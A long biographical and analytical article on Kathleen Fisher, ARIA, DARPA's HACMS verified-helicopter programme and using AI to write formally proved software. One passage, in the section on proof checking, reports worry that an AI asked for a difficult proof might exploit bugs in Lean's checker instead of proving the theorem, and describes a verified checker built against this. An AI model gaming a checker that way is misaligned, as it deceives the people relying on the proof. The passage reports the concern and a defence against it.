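# Kathleen Fisher: from DARPA's Information Innovation Office to heading Britain's ARIA

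## Fisher's career and the agency she runs

Kathleen Fisher is an American computer scientist who became chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in February 2026. ARIA is a British public body that pays for research too speculative for most other funders. Fisher specialises in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. Before ARIA she worked twice at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. There she created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme whose software kept a team of hackers from taking over a helicopter in flight.

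Her appointment is relevant to AI assurance because ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI and for what AI produces. At DARPA, Fisher ran research on proving software secure against attackers, and she has since argued for having AI write software that comes with proofs. Her agency also funds research on guarantees about how AI systems themselves behave, but she is not known for doing such research.

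Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving, in a form a machine can check, that software or another system has a stated property. For example, a tester can run a program that alphabetizes names on only some lists, but a proof covers every possible list. The proof is relative to a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. Here the specification must require that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the names that went in. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A proof checker, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. Formal verification is the use of these techniques to prove that a system meets its specification. Assurance is a broader term for justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has the properties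 its makers claim. In *100 days in* (2026), an ARIA interview marking her hundredth day, Fisher called formal methods "the epitome of trust" in some ways, but also "really hard to work with".

### From AT&T Labs to RAND

Fisher earned her PhD in computer science at Stanford and went straight to AT&T Labs, the telephone company's research arm. She told ARIA that she had pursued research for its own sake at university, but the move changed how she thought about it because "impact was everything" at AT&T. She has been a professor at Tufts University in Massachusetts since 2011, according to Chemistry World. That year she also began her first term at DARPA, as a programme manager.

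That term lasted until 2014. Besides HACMS, she started Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning, a programme on languages that let a programmer write down a statistical model and have the computer work out what the data imply. HACMS ran until 2017, so other people managed its last three years. According to SXSW London's speaker biography, *Kathleen Fisher*, DARPA gave HACMS a "Game Changer" award in 2023 as the most influential programme of the decade.

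Back at Tufts, she chaired the computer science department from 2016 to 2021. In October 2021 she returned to DARPA as deputy director of the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which funds work on computing, cybersecurity and AI, and in May 2022 she became its director. When ARIA announced her appointment, it put the office's portfolio at $500 million, with more than 50 programmes and more than 20 programme managers. It also credited her with the AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest in automated software security.

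Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, reported that Fisher had directed I2O for three years and was by then heading the cybersecurity initiative at RAND, a research organisation based in California. She became director in May 2022, so she left DARPA around the middle of 2025, give or take a few months. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) says she spent seven years at DARPA as a programme director. That total is about right for her two terms combined, though she spent the second running an office.

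Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) wrongly describes Fisher as the current chair of computer science at Tufts, a post she had given up four years earlier. Foresight Institute's *Kathleen Fisher*, a biography from her time as I2O director, dates the chair to 2016–2021 and lists her as an adjunct professor afterwards. Lewin also puts the chair in the past. ARIA presumably meant RAND when it wrote that she was leaving "one of America's most prestigious research institutions".

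### How ARIA works

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* established ARIA. The Act received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (2022), but some provisions came into force only on 25 January 2023. This is probably why Fisher dated the Act to 2023 in the hundred-day interview. She also said that it authorised the agency for ten years, which is not quite right either.

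Ministers may not dissolve ARIA until late February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. The agency continues after that date unless ministers dissolve it, which requires them to consult ARIA and get approval from both Houses of Parliament. When Fisher spoke in May 2026 of what ARIA should show "over the next seven years", less than six years of this protection remained.

Parliament also wrote a tolerance of failure into the law by allowing ARIA to give "particular weight" to the large benefits that could come from research with a high risk of failing. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, overstated this when he wrote in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk. The Act only permits one, and whoever runs the agency chooses how much risk to take.

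The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds ARIA. The government first set aside £800 million for five years, and in June 2025 it promised "at least £1 billion" over the four years to 2030. Lewin puts the figure at £1.22 billion for 2027 to 2030. Actual spending has been much lower, because programmes take time to start. In the year to March 2026 ARIA spent £152.3 million, up from £30.7 million the year before, against an authorised limit of £183.9 million. It had 86 staff and £514.1 million in active research agreements. Fisher arrived less than two months before that year ended, so these figures are for the agency she inherited from her predecessor, Ilan Gur. She had already run something of roughly ARIA's size, which helps to explain why ARIA wanted her. I2O's $500 million came to about £385 million at the time.

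ARIA's Programme Directors make most of its important decisions. They are scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who leave their usual work for a fixed term, normally three years with a possible two more (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). A director designs a programme, chooses the research teams (which ARIA calls Creators), sets their technical goals and can redirect or stop their funding. The arrangement follows DARPA's, where Fisher also worked under a fixed term. She described such a term as "an invitation to be bold", because a deadline forces a person to decide. Under ARIA's rule, David "davidad" Dalrymple handed over Safeguarded AI in spring 2026, after leading it for almost three years, to Nora Ammann, the programme's science and technology lead. Chief executives are also limited to two appointments of up to five years each, so Fisher's first term must end by February 2031.

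Many grant-makers fund a project and read the results some years later. Fisher told ARIA that the agency instead monitors progress constantly, moving money towards teams that are succeeding and cutting it where the work is failing. ARIA says it finished the year £31.7 million under its limit because it adjusts funding as evidence comes in and does not try to spend the full amount. That fairly describes the method, but the totals alone don't show how much of the underspend came from stopping weak work and how much was money ARIA had not yet managed to spend.

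Fisher says every programme has a "North Star", a distant goal, with metrics for judging whether the work is getting closer. In her view, a programme that misses its goal fails badly only if nobody learns anything from it. Her example is a DARPA programme manager who, by her account, saw that an attempt to make synthetic blood would not succeed but noticed that the underlying technology might speed up vaccine production. He put a small sum into Moderna, a Massachusetts company that went on to produce mRNA vaccines.

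The Moderna example makes the theory look rather better than it should, since very few failed programmes include a success like Moderna. "Did we learn anything?" is also an easy test to pass, as nearly any competent research team learns something. Judging a failure therefore depends on the metrics. If a director fixes them in advance and publishes the result, outsiders can tell whether the failure was useful or just expensive. ARIA introduced an annual evaluation of its programmes during 2025–26, mostly before Fisher arrived, to inform decisions on where to invest next.

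### The succession and the question of defence

Gur's departure became public in June 2025. ARIA's *A new chapter* (2025) presented it as planned, since the post was always meant to be temporary, and announced a worldwide search with a deadline of 3 August. The interview panel consisted of Clifford, the government's chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, Jason Chin and Cheryl Martin. ARIA received 314 applications and named Fisher on 19 November 2025, with a start in February 2026. Under the Act, the chair makes the appointment and the Secretary of State must consent but may refuse only on national security grounds, so ministers had little say over what kind of scientist got the job.

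Times Higher Education wrote that choosing someone who had run "military-aligned programmes" was likely to raise questions about a turn towards defence at ARIA. The precedent was the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Ministers wanted it to do more defence work, and it had recently made defence one of its main challenges.

ARIA wrote in reply that its mission "stays the same", as does its model of long-term funding under Programme Directors. It made no commitment on defence either way. McLean, who also sits on ARIA's board, called the appointment "fantastic" and spoke of breakthroughs "for the benefit of everyone", which also leaves the matter open.

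The law is more helpful here than the press statements. The Act requires ARIA to have regard to economic growth, scientific innovation and quality of life, but doesn't mention defence among these aims. It also lets the Secretary of State give ARIA binding directions whenever national security seems to require it. A government that wanted a more military ARIA could use that power under any chief executive.

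Little in Fisher's conduct so far supports the worry. Asked what she took from DARPA, she named the power of a clear mission, and contrasted DARPA's mission of national security with ARIA's aim of making "the UK and the world a better place". None of the research areas ARIA announced under her in August 2026 is a defence area. The nearest to one is Safeguarded AI's turn towards cybersecurity. ARIA attributes that turn to faster progress in AI than it had expected, and secure software is as useful to a hospital as to an army. Still, Fisher started only in February 2026 and inherited nearly all the current programmes. The first Programme Directors recruited under her start in May 2027, and their programmes will be much better evidence.

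### What Fisher has changed

DARPA works for a defence department that can buy what its research produces. ARIA has no such customer, and all its programmes are temporary. Fisher described the resulting problem by asking, "Who comes onto the field next?" Her first response was to have every Programme Director write, and keep revising, an "impact maximisation plan" on who might take up the programme's results, why they would want to, and how. The aim is to get research across the "valley of death", the gap between a laboratory result and a product that somebody will pay to make. ARIA is also creating the post of Chief Translation Officer for the same purpose, alongside a Chief Science and Technology Officer to look after technical quality.

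This kind of impact is hard to measure, as one of Fisher's favourite examples shows. A team working on climate tipping points needed a battery that would run sensors in the Greenland cold. Amodo Design, an engineering firm that ARIA pays to help its researchers, took three months to produce one. In the May interview, Fisher said this would otherwise have taken at least 18 months. In her statement for the annual report, published in July, she put the alternative at "up to four years" and the gain at a "tenfold compression". Three months is a sixfold gain over 18 months and a sixteenfold gain over four years. According to another part of the report, Amodo speeds up teams by up to 12 months. Nobody doubts that the battery arrived quickly, but the size of the benefit depends on a guess about what would have happened without ARIA, and that guess has varied.

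Amodo is one of ARIA's Activation Partners, the investors, accelerators and engineering firms that it engages to turn research into companies. These partners were the main point of contention when Fisher gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 8 September 2026. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of them were American, and feared that they would become "acquisition partners" who took the best of ARIA's intellectual property abroad. Fisher replied that the partners must set up British operations and invest all the money in Britain, and that what matters most is that a young company "doesn't die". She did not see a large risk, and added that keeping such firms in the country was a job for the whole British system, not just for ARIA.

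ARIA's accounts support her narrower point that partners do their contracted work in the UK and that ARIA's money does not go into their venture funds. But Drayson's objection was about a later stage. A company can start in Cambridge with ARIA's help, grow with American capital and end up American-owned, and a rule about where the early work takes place doesn't prevent that. Fisher's answer amounts to accepting that risk so that the company can exist at all, which is defensible but doesn't resolve Drayson's worry.

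She conceded more about funding outside the south-east, telling the peers, "We are not where we want to be." About 68 per cent of the research funding ARIA awarded in 2025–26 went to London, the East of England (which includes Cambridge) and the South East (which includes Oxford). She also said that ARIA, unlike DARPA, "still has to prove its existence", and that it depends on UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, for basic science.

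Clifford resigned as chair the day before the hearing. He had taken a job managing international affairs at Anthropic, the American AI company, and at first meant to keep both posts. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had called this a "clear conflict of interest". The conflict mattered because ARIA funds research on AI safety. Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Fisher told the Lords that she understood the concern, that ARIA had played no part in the decision, and that its chair must not have a conflict that impedes the agency.

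Fisher's largest change to ARIA's structure was to have the agency, rather than each new Programme Director, choose where to look for breakthroughs. ARIA groups its programmes into "opportunity spaces", broad areas where it thinks research could open up new possibilities. Until 2026 each new director spent the first months in post defining one. In ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, a note of 3 August 2026, Fisher announced seven spaces fixed in advance, replacing 14 earlier ones, so that new directors can begin finding researchers and building programmes at once. Her reason was that directors in supposedly separate areas kept running into the same technologies and engineering problems. Existing programmes and funding commitments continue as before.

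Saving a few months is a real gain for a director on a three-year term. But directors lose some of the freedom that ARIA advertises, because the agency now largely makes their first and most open-ended decision. Fisher maintains that the spaces give direction while leaving directors free to follow the science, and she expects to revise them. They are certainly wide enough to allow that freedom; one covers both food and materials. The new arrangement is closer to DARPA's, where a programme manager joins an office, such as I2O, whose field is already settled.

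One of the seven spaces, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", has absorbed Mathematics for Safe AI and two other spaces, on trust and on collective decision-making. Safeguarded AI grew out of Mathematics for Safe AI. Fisher said she would place her own programme in "Trust Everything, Everywhere" if she were joining as a Programme Director, "because that is my personal area of expertise" (The Sociable, *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate*, 2026).

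## What it means to prove software secure: the HACMS helicopter

### From type checks to full correctness

The value of a proof about software depends first on which property it establishes. Fisher described the range of properties in December 2025 on *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She put type systems at the easy end. A type system is the part of a programming language that tracks what kind of data each piece of a program handles. The Java compiler, for example, checks that a program never tries to add a number to a function. The programmer gets this proof without knowing any logic, but it is weak, because a program can pass the check and still do entirely the wrong thing.

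Memory safety matters more against attackers. A memory-safe program cannot read or overwrite memory it is not allowed to access. C, the language of much low-level software, does not guarantee this, which allows attackers to overwrite neighbouring memory by sending a program more data than it has room for. Memory safety prevents this kind of attack, though a memory-safe program may still grant access to the wrong person.

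Full functional correctness, the strongest guarantee in Fisher's range, means that everything a program does agrees with a complete specification. The usual examples are CompCert and seL4. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into a processor's own instructions. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the original program. seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system. An Australian team proved that its code matches its specification and that it can keep programs in separate compartments from interfering with one another. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) write in *The HACMS program* that the existence of CompCert and seL4 was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS.

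Stronger guarantees require more labour. Facebook's tool INFER checks a change to the company's code in under ten minutes, but it proves only the absence of two common kinds of error. Proofs like seL4's required people with doctoral-level training, and in 2017 they covered programs of at most about 100,000 lines.

CompCert also provides unusually clear evidence that a proof can prevent bugs. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that his tool for testing compilers with random programs had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that Leroy had not verified and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tool found no wrong translations in the part that the proof covered.

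### Rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

HACMS tested whether such methods could protect a whole vehicle. Its air team, led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins, worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, which all of them could examine. Boeing's engineers, the only ones with access to the helicopter, then applied the tools to it.

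A red team first attacked the unmodified versions of both aircraft. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft itself. Nobody expected much security from a hobby drone, but Fisher recalls that Boeing's engineers were quite surprised by the attack on their helicopter, the Little Bird. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team got into it within an hour, through flaws involving third-party components. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

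Three 18-month phases followed, and the red team attacked the rebuilt vehicles at the end of each. According to Fisher's summary, *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the team had the source code and design documents, and its members attended design meetings. The team therefore did not fail for lack of knowledge about the system.

DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, says the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software in the first phase. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language the software company Galois created for the programme. Ivory leaves out the features of C that cause memory errors, such as arithmetic on memory addresses, so the C code its compiler generates is memory-safe.

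Most of the 80,000 lines of code did not have a guarantee like seL4's. seL4's developers explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that Ivory alone gives good grounds for believing that code will not crash or corrupt memory. It gives much weaker grounds for believing that the code computes the right answer.

Messages from the ground needed separate treatment. A parser turns incoming data into a form the rest of a program can use, so it is the first code to handle whatever an attacker sends. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* links roughly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a standard public catalogue to parsing. The HACMS researchers wrote a grammar, an exact set of rules for what counts as a valid message, and used a tool to generate the parser from it instead of writing the code by hand. The aircraft drops any message that breaks the rules.

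The engineers also described each aircraft as a whole in AADL, a language for specifying a system's components and which of them may send data to which others. To show that the aircraft obeys only genuine commands from its ground station, they needed sound encryption, and every path to the controls had to run through the component that decrypts and authenticates messages. Their analysis tools checked the second condition by tracing the paths of commands through the whole model.

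A result about a model holds for a real aircraft only if the running software has no connections that the model lacks. seL4 enforced this on the mission computer, which communicated with the ground and directed the separate flight computer. seL4 allows only the channels listed in its configuration, which another tool generated from the model.

By the end of the first phase, the researchers had proved that the quadcopter's software was memory-safe and would ignore any malformed or unauthenticated message. They had also proved that any valid command the aircraft received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed.

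Boeing could not start from scratch on the Little Bird, whose mission computer alone ran 87,000 lines of C++. The engineers first put all of that software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) on top of seL4. This step alone made nothing safer, but it let them split the software into compartments and then rewrite the critical ones. John Launchbury, who managed HACMS after Fisher, compared the process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

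### The attack from the camera compartment

For the second phase, DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights over the compartment that held the camera software and an ordinary copy of Linux, so the team could install any code it liked there. This simulated an attacker who had already got in through flawed commercial software, and everyone involved expected Linux to have flaws.

The red team could crash its own compartment. Fisher mentions a fork bomb, a program that keeps copying itself until the computer can do nothing else. No proof ruled this out, since nobody had verified the camera software or Linux. But Linux was running in a virtual machine, so only that machine crashed, and the rest of the system restarted it.

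The attackers could not alter software in the other compartments because of two theorems about seL4. One is that no component can gain more authority than the access policy gives it, and the other is that no component can change data that the policy does not let it change. The encryption keys were in a separate component whose memory the camera compartment could not read. That component was also the only route to the flight computer, and it forwarded only authenticated commands. The attackers could still send false camera data to the mission-management software, which had to be carefully designed to check what it received, because seL4 controls who may send a message but not whether the message is true.

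McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, describes an attack on a quadcopter without these barriers. The attackers entered through the camera software, overwrote the encryption keys with their own and replaced the ground station with one they controlled. On the original Little Bird, a virus on a USB stick spread from the data logger to the camera and disabled it. The crew had to abort the mission because the camera could help to guide the aircraft. On the rebuilt helicopter, the virus did not spread beyond the data logger.

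The HACMS guarantee was narrow. The design kept an attacker who started inside the camera compartment from taking over the aircraft, but the attacker could still ruin a mission that depended on the camera. Protecting control of the aircraft matters more, but a commander might care about both.

Fisher was not surprised that the red team failed. She told Quanta Magazine, for *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), that the result was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check." The check was worthwhile because an attacker might stumble on a false assumption that the proof could not reveal.

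DARPA later invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2021 to attack the quadcopter, and nobody took control of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The attackers could do whatever they liked to the camera. DARPA had disabled the quadcopter so it couldn't fly, partly to comply with safety rules. A few days at a convention is a weaker test than six weeks of work by professionals who had followed the design from the start, though it brought in attackers DARPA had not chosen.

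### When the piloted flight took place

In the last and best-known test, the red team attacked the Little Bird in mid-air with people on board, and again could not get out of its compartment. ARIA opened its announcement of Fisher's appointment with this flight but dated it to 2014, about three years too early.

DARPA showed the quadcopter in May 2014, as Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* confirms. In March 2015 Engadget's *The Pentagon wants unhackable drone helicopters by 2018* reported that engineers were still recoding the Little Bird. The red team attacked the helicopter on the ground that summer. Avionics Magazine (2016) reported plans for a final flight test in early 2017, and seL4's developers date the flight under attack to February 2017. Fisher and DARPA both place it at the end of the programme, which is consistent with that date. They also say two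 test pilots were on board, whereas the developers mention only a safety pilot, who never touched the controls.

Fisher left in 2014, after roughly the first phase. Launchbury and Raymond Richards managed the later phases, so both attacks from inside the Little Bird's camera compartment happened under her successors, who continued the approach she had started.

### "Unhackable" and the assumptions behind a proof

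Journalists have often called the HACMS aircraft "unhackable", and DARPA's 2025 paper comes close in saying that a proof of correct software "implies someone cannot hack it." Fisher has usually been more careful. In 2014 she told AFCEA that such systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks" (*DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*). In the 2025 podcast she said of the quadcopter, "There are still assumptions", and she thought somebody could probably break into it, most likely through the hardware.

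HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and, in its basic design, that attackers had no physical access, although the last phase added an infected USB stick and a camera supplied with malicious software. Nobody could prove that commands would get through if an enemy jammed the radio. The theorems about seL4 exclude timing channels, in which the time operations take can reveal one program's secrets to another.

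Parts of the software also lacked proofs. The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that was not formally verified, because the computer's hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues judged this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. The engineers had strong theorems about many of the components but used informal argument to connect them to the security of the whole aircraft.

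A faulty specification is harder to guard against. Bryan Parno, then at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that it is easy to say "don't leak my password" but that turning this into mathematics "takes some thinking." The HACMS team deliberately wrote requirements that treat every order from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because the military may want to give such an order. A thief with the operator's credentials could therefore crash the Little Bird, and the proofs would still hold.

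The evidence supports the claim that particular kinds of software attack on the helicopter cannot succeed while the stated assumptions hold, so "unhackable" overstates the result. The red team wrote in its final report that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack", and it found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. That is still far better than ordinary software. Fisher compares computer security today to a house with its doors and windows open, and she wants to get them closed and locked.

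### What a proof costs

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the seL4 team's own account, puts the work at about 25 person-years when the team first completed the proof in 2009. The kernel then had 9,300 lines of code, 8,700 in C and 600 in assembly, and the proof had 200,000 lines. That works out to about 370 lines of kernel code per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,700 person-years.

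This is only an illustration, because effort does not grow in proportion to length. The seL4 total includes research and new tools that a second team could reuse, and the developers thought they could repeat the job in under ten person-years. At that rate a million lines would need fewer than 1,100 person-years. Microkernels are also unusually hard to verify because their parts depend closely on one another. Leroy needed only three person-years for the CompCert compiler, which works in a series of steps that he could prove one at a time. But a program of a million lines may have far more interactions between its parts, and software that does many things at once is especially hard to reason about. The seL4 team also left about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and all the assembly code, out of the proof.

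Testing and early use had exposed 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the team found 144 more during verification. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, argued in a 2016 post on his blog microkerneldude, *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, that the kernel had cost only two to three times as much as low-assurance software. He also thought it was much cheaper than software that had gone through traditional high-assurance certification.

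HACMS reduced the effort by proving less of the code. In the words of seL4's developers, "not all code has to be assured to the highest level." After Boeing moved the flight computer to VxWorks, the Little Bird's two computers ran about 127,000 lines of code in total. Proving all of it at seL4's rate would have taken some 340 person-years. Instead, the engineers reused a kernel that others had already proved correct, rewrote the critical parts in a safer language and left the camera software as it was.

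This argument is good where security depends mainly on keeping components apart, as it did on the helicopter. It is weaker where security depends on a large component doing a complicated job correctly, because isolating that component does not help if the fault is inside it. seL4's developers acknowledge that their approach brings diminishing returns in such cases. The effort required for proof therefore still matters, and Fisher now expects AI to reduce it.

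### How far the methods have spread

In its last phase HACMS tried its tools on other military systems, including satellites and self-driving trucks. Congress then used a defence authorisation act to direct the Pentagon to study the programme's methods. The largest users have been technology companies. Byron Cook, who leads this work at Amazon Web Services, said on the same podcast as Fisher that his company had proved correct the code that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud. He said this code runs more than a billion times a second.

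ARIA credits HACMS with providing the "blueprint" for such work at large technology companies, which is probably too generous, at least for Amazon. Amazon's engineers had published an account of their use of formal methods by 2014, before anyone had tested the Little Bird's new software in flight. Fisher and her co-authors cite that account as a sign that the time was right for formal methods.

Defence contractors have been slower. In July 2026 Darren Cofer, who had worked on HACMS at Rockwell Collins, wrote in *Compositional Reasoning for Defense and Aerospace Systems* that companies building national security systems still faced barriers to adoption. His employer, now called Collins Aerospace, leads a team in PROVERS, a DARPA programme that tries to remove those barriers and has its own red team. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*, the programme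 lasts 42 months and aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary software developers without disrupting their work much.

An early result resembles the first step on the Little Bird. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4, and the drones completed a surveillance mission in simulation. The test showed that existing software can run on a verified kernel, but not that the drone software was itself correct. Collins described the work as a basis for applying formal methods further.

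At DARPA, Fisher also led Resilient Software Systems, an initiative to get these tools into wider military use. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* reports that the US Air Force agreed in 2025 to apply the tools to its MQ-9 Reaper drone. But Collins Aerospace (2026) still listed tools designed for specialists and the difficulty of scaling up to real systems among the obstacles. The company is now investigating, in a small DARPA project, whether generative AI could let ordinary product engineers build and maintain verified systems.

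## Fisher's argument for having AI write proved software

Fisher linked AI to proof before chatbots became popular. In *Resilient, adaptable, and secure systems*, slides from her time as I2O director, Fisher (2022) proposed building systems "with proofs of correctness" and using AI to do so faster. She made the case most fully in December 2025 on The Cognitive Revolution, alongside Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services. She said that existing software is full of flaws, which AI makes easier to exploit, but that proof removes whole kinds of flaw at once and AI can now search for the proofs. In her view, checked proofs can then be used to train better models, and AI companies would compete to write secure code if somebody measured its security. She thinks society lacks the motivation to do this more than the technology.

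A proof obtained this way is about the program. It guarantees nothing about how the AI that wrote the program will behave elsewhere.

### More capable attackers

Fisher says AI helps attackers at every stage of a cyberattack and at every level of skill, from beginners running other people's tools to hackers working for governments. Some of her colleagues are reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code. She considers them among the best in the world and says they are "shocked" at how much AI tools can do alone.

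These attackers have many vulnerabilities to exploit. In her February keynote, *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World*, Fisher (2025) cited a Synopsys report in which 84 per cent of codebases contained at least one vulnerability and 74 per cent a high-risk one.

In her keynote, Fisher predicted that AI would make both attack and defence easier, but left open which side would benefit more. None of the above shows that attackers do. Her case for proof does not depend on the answer, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender who patches flaws one at a time has to find them all. A proof rules out every flaw of a given kind, including those nobody has found.

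### Removing a kind of flaw

The best evidence that this works on a large scale comes from memory safety. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects code it cannot show to be memory-safe, unless the programmer explicitly switches off some of the checks. In her keynote, Fisher described Rust as a theorem prover that "tricks programmers into doing proofs of memory safety."

SiliconANGLE reports that memory errors accounted for roughly 75 per cent of Google's vulnerabilities in 2019 and under 20 per cent by 2025. A share can fall just because other flaws increased, so it is more telling that, according to the same article, Google had no reports of new memory-safety vulnerabilities in five million lines of newly written, safer code.

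But more than four-fifths of Google's vulnerabilities are now of other kinds, and ruling those out usually takes a specification of what each program should do. Some attacks also bypass the code's guarantees. In her keynote, Fisher described how a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the project behind XZ, a compression tool for Linux, and planted a back door. Memory safety does not protect against a malicious programmer. Fisher allows for this in her forecast, expecting that an all-out effort on software would leave hardware and people as the source of "almost all of the vulnerabilities."

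### Why a proof is hard to find and easy to check

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one on each pass through a loop, and its author wants to prove that the total is always n(n+1)/2. The proof needs an inductive invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. A suitable invariant here is that the total after i passes is i(i+1)/2.

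Checking it takes three steps:

- Before the first pass, i is 0 and the total is 0, as the formula requires.
- If the formula holds after i passes, the next pass adds i+1. The new total is i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is the same formula with i+1 in place of i.
- After n passes, the formula gives n(n+1)/2.

A machine can do all of this, but somebody had to think of the formula, and no method can find a suitable invariant for every program. Cook explained that other properties require other inventions. Proving that a loop eventually stops, for example, requires a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. When several parts of a program run at once, the proof needs a statement of what each part may assume about the others. Cook says generative AI is now good at proposing all of these, and older automated tools can check the proposals. A wrong guess wastes only computing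 time, because the checker rejects it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows that computers can quickly check an AI-written proof too long for anyone to read in a day. Levent Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independently written checker got through the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

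Fisher is therefore right that nobody needs to trust the AI, but somebody still has to trust the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, including some in Lean's own checker and its rivals. People began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to, but he built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was one of several checkers the Lean and Mathlib communities used on the Riemann proof.

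### From theorems to working programs

AI's record on software is more mixed. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for a program and its proof. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of the proof.

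Those results date from September 2025, and models have improved since. The same researchers reported that success on an older test, which asks models to restore missing proof hints in Dafny programs, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 per cent counts every task that at least one model solved. The best single model solved about 89 per cent.

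Scores fall sharply when the AI has to write the specification too. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. The strongest model wrote correct code from a plain-English description 97.51 per cent of the time. It succeeded on 57.16 per cent of the specifications and 13.82 per cent of the proofs, and got everything right on only 6.76 per cent of the problems.

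These problems are also small. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that the programs in some Dafny benchmarks average 19 lines, whereas even a small kernel like seL4 has thousands. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents such as Claude Code did better at proofs about programs than specialised systems. It also notes that earlier benchmarks mostly left out two things that make real software hard to verify: concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, and shared memory that those parts can change. Researchers have started on this harder material. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching.

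AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet struggle with programming exercises. Few programs need ideas as deep as those in that proof, but much of the difficulty with software is in setting up the problem. Experts had already written and vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. An engineer seldom has a specification to start from, and must also describe the operating system and hardware that the program depends on.

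Software also keeps changing, unlike a theorem. Cook said that renaming a variable can turn a three-second proof search into one that takes 400 seconds or never finishes. He thinks generative AI will also help repair proofs that break when software changes. When the podcast's host asked whether GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which had not yet been released, would be "basically superhuman" at writing secure code on the first try, Cook said yes. The benchmark results above come from earlier models, so they don't show whether he was right.

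### Training data and a race between companies

Programmers have written relatively little in formal languages, so models have had few examples to learn from. Fisher proposes having AI produce the examples. A model attempts many proofs, the checker discards the bad ones, and developers train the next model on the rest. She told ARIA that AI will advance fastest in fields where a researcher can tell at once whether an answer is right, and she counts computer science and mathematics among them.

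She also wants a good public benchmark for secure and verified code, so that the leading AI companies race to produce "really good code" instead of just more code. The plan is plausible because companies do compete on published scores, which also makes the choice of score very important.

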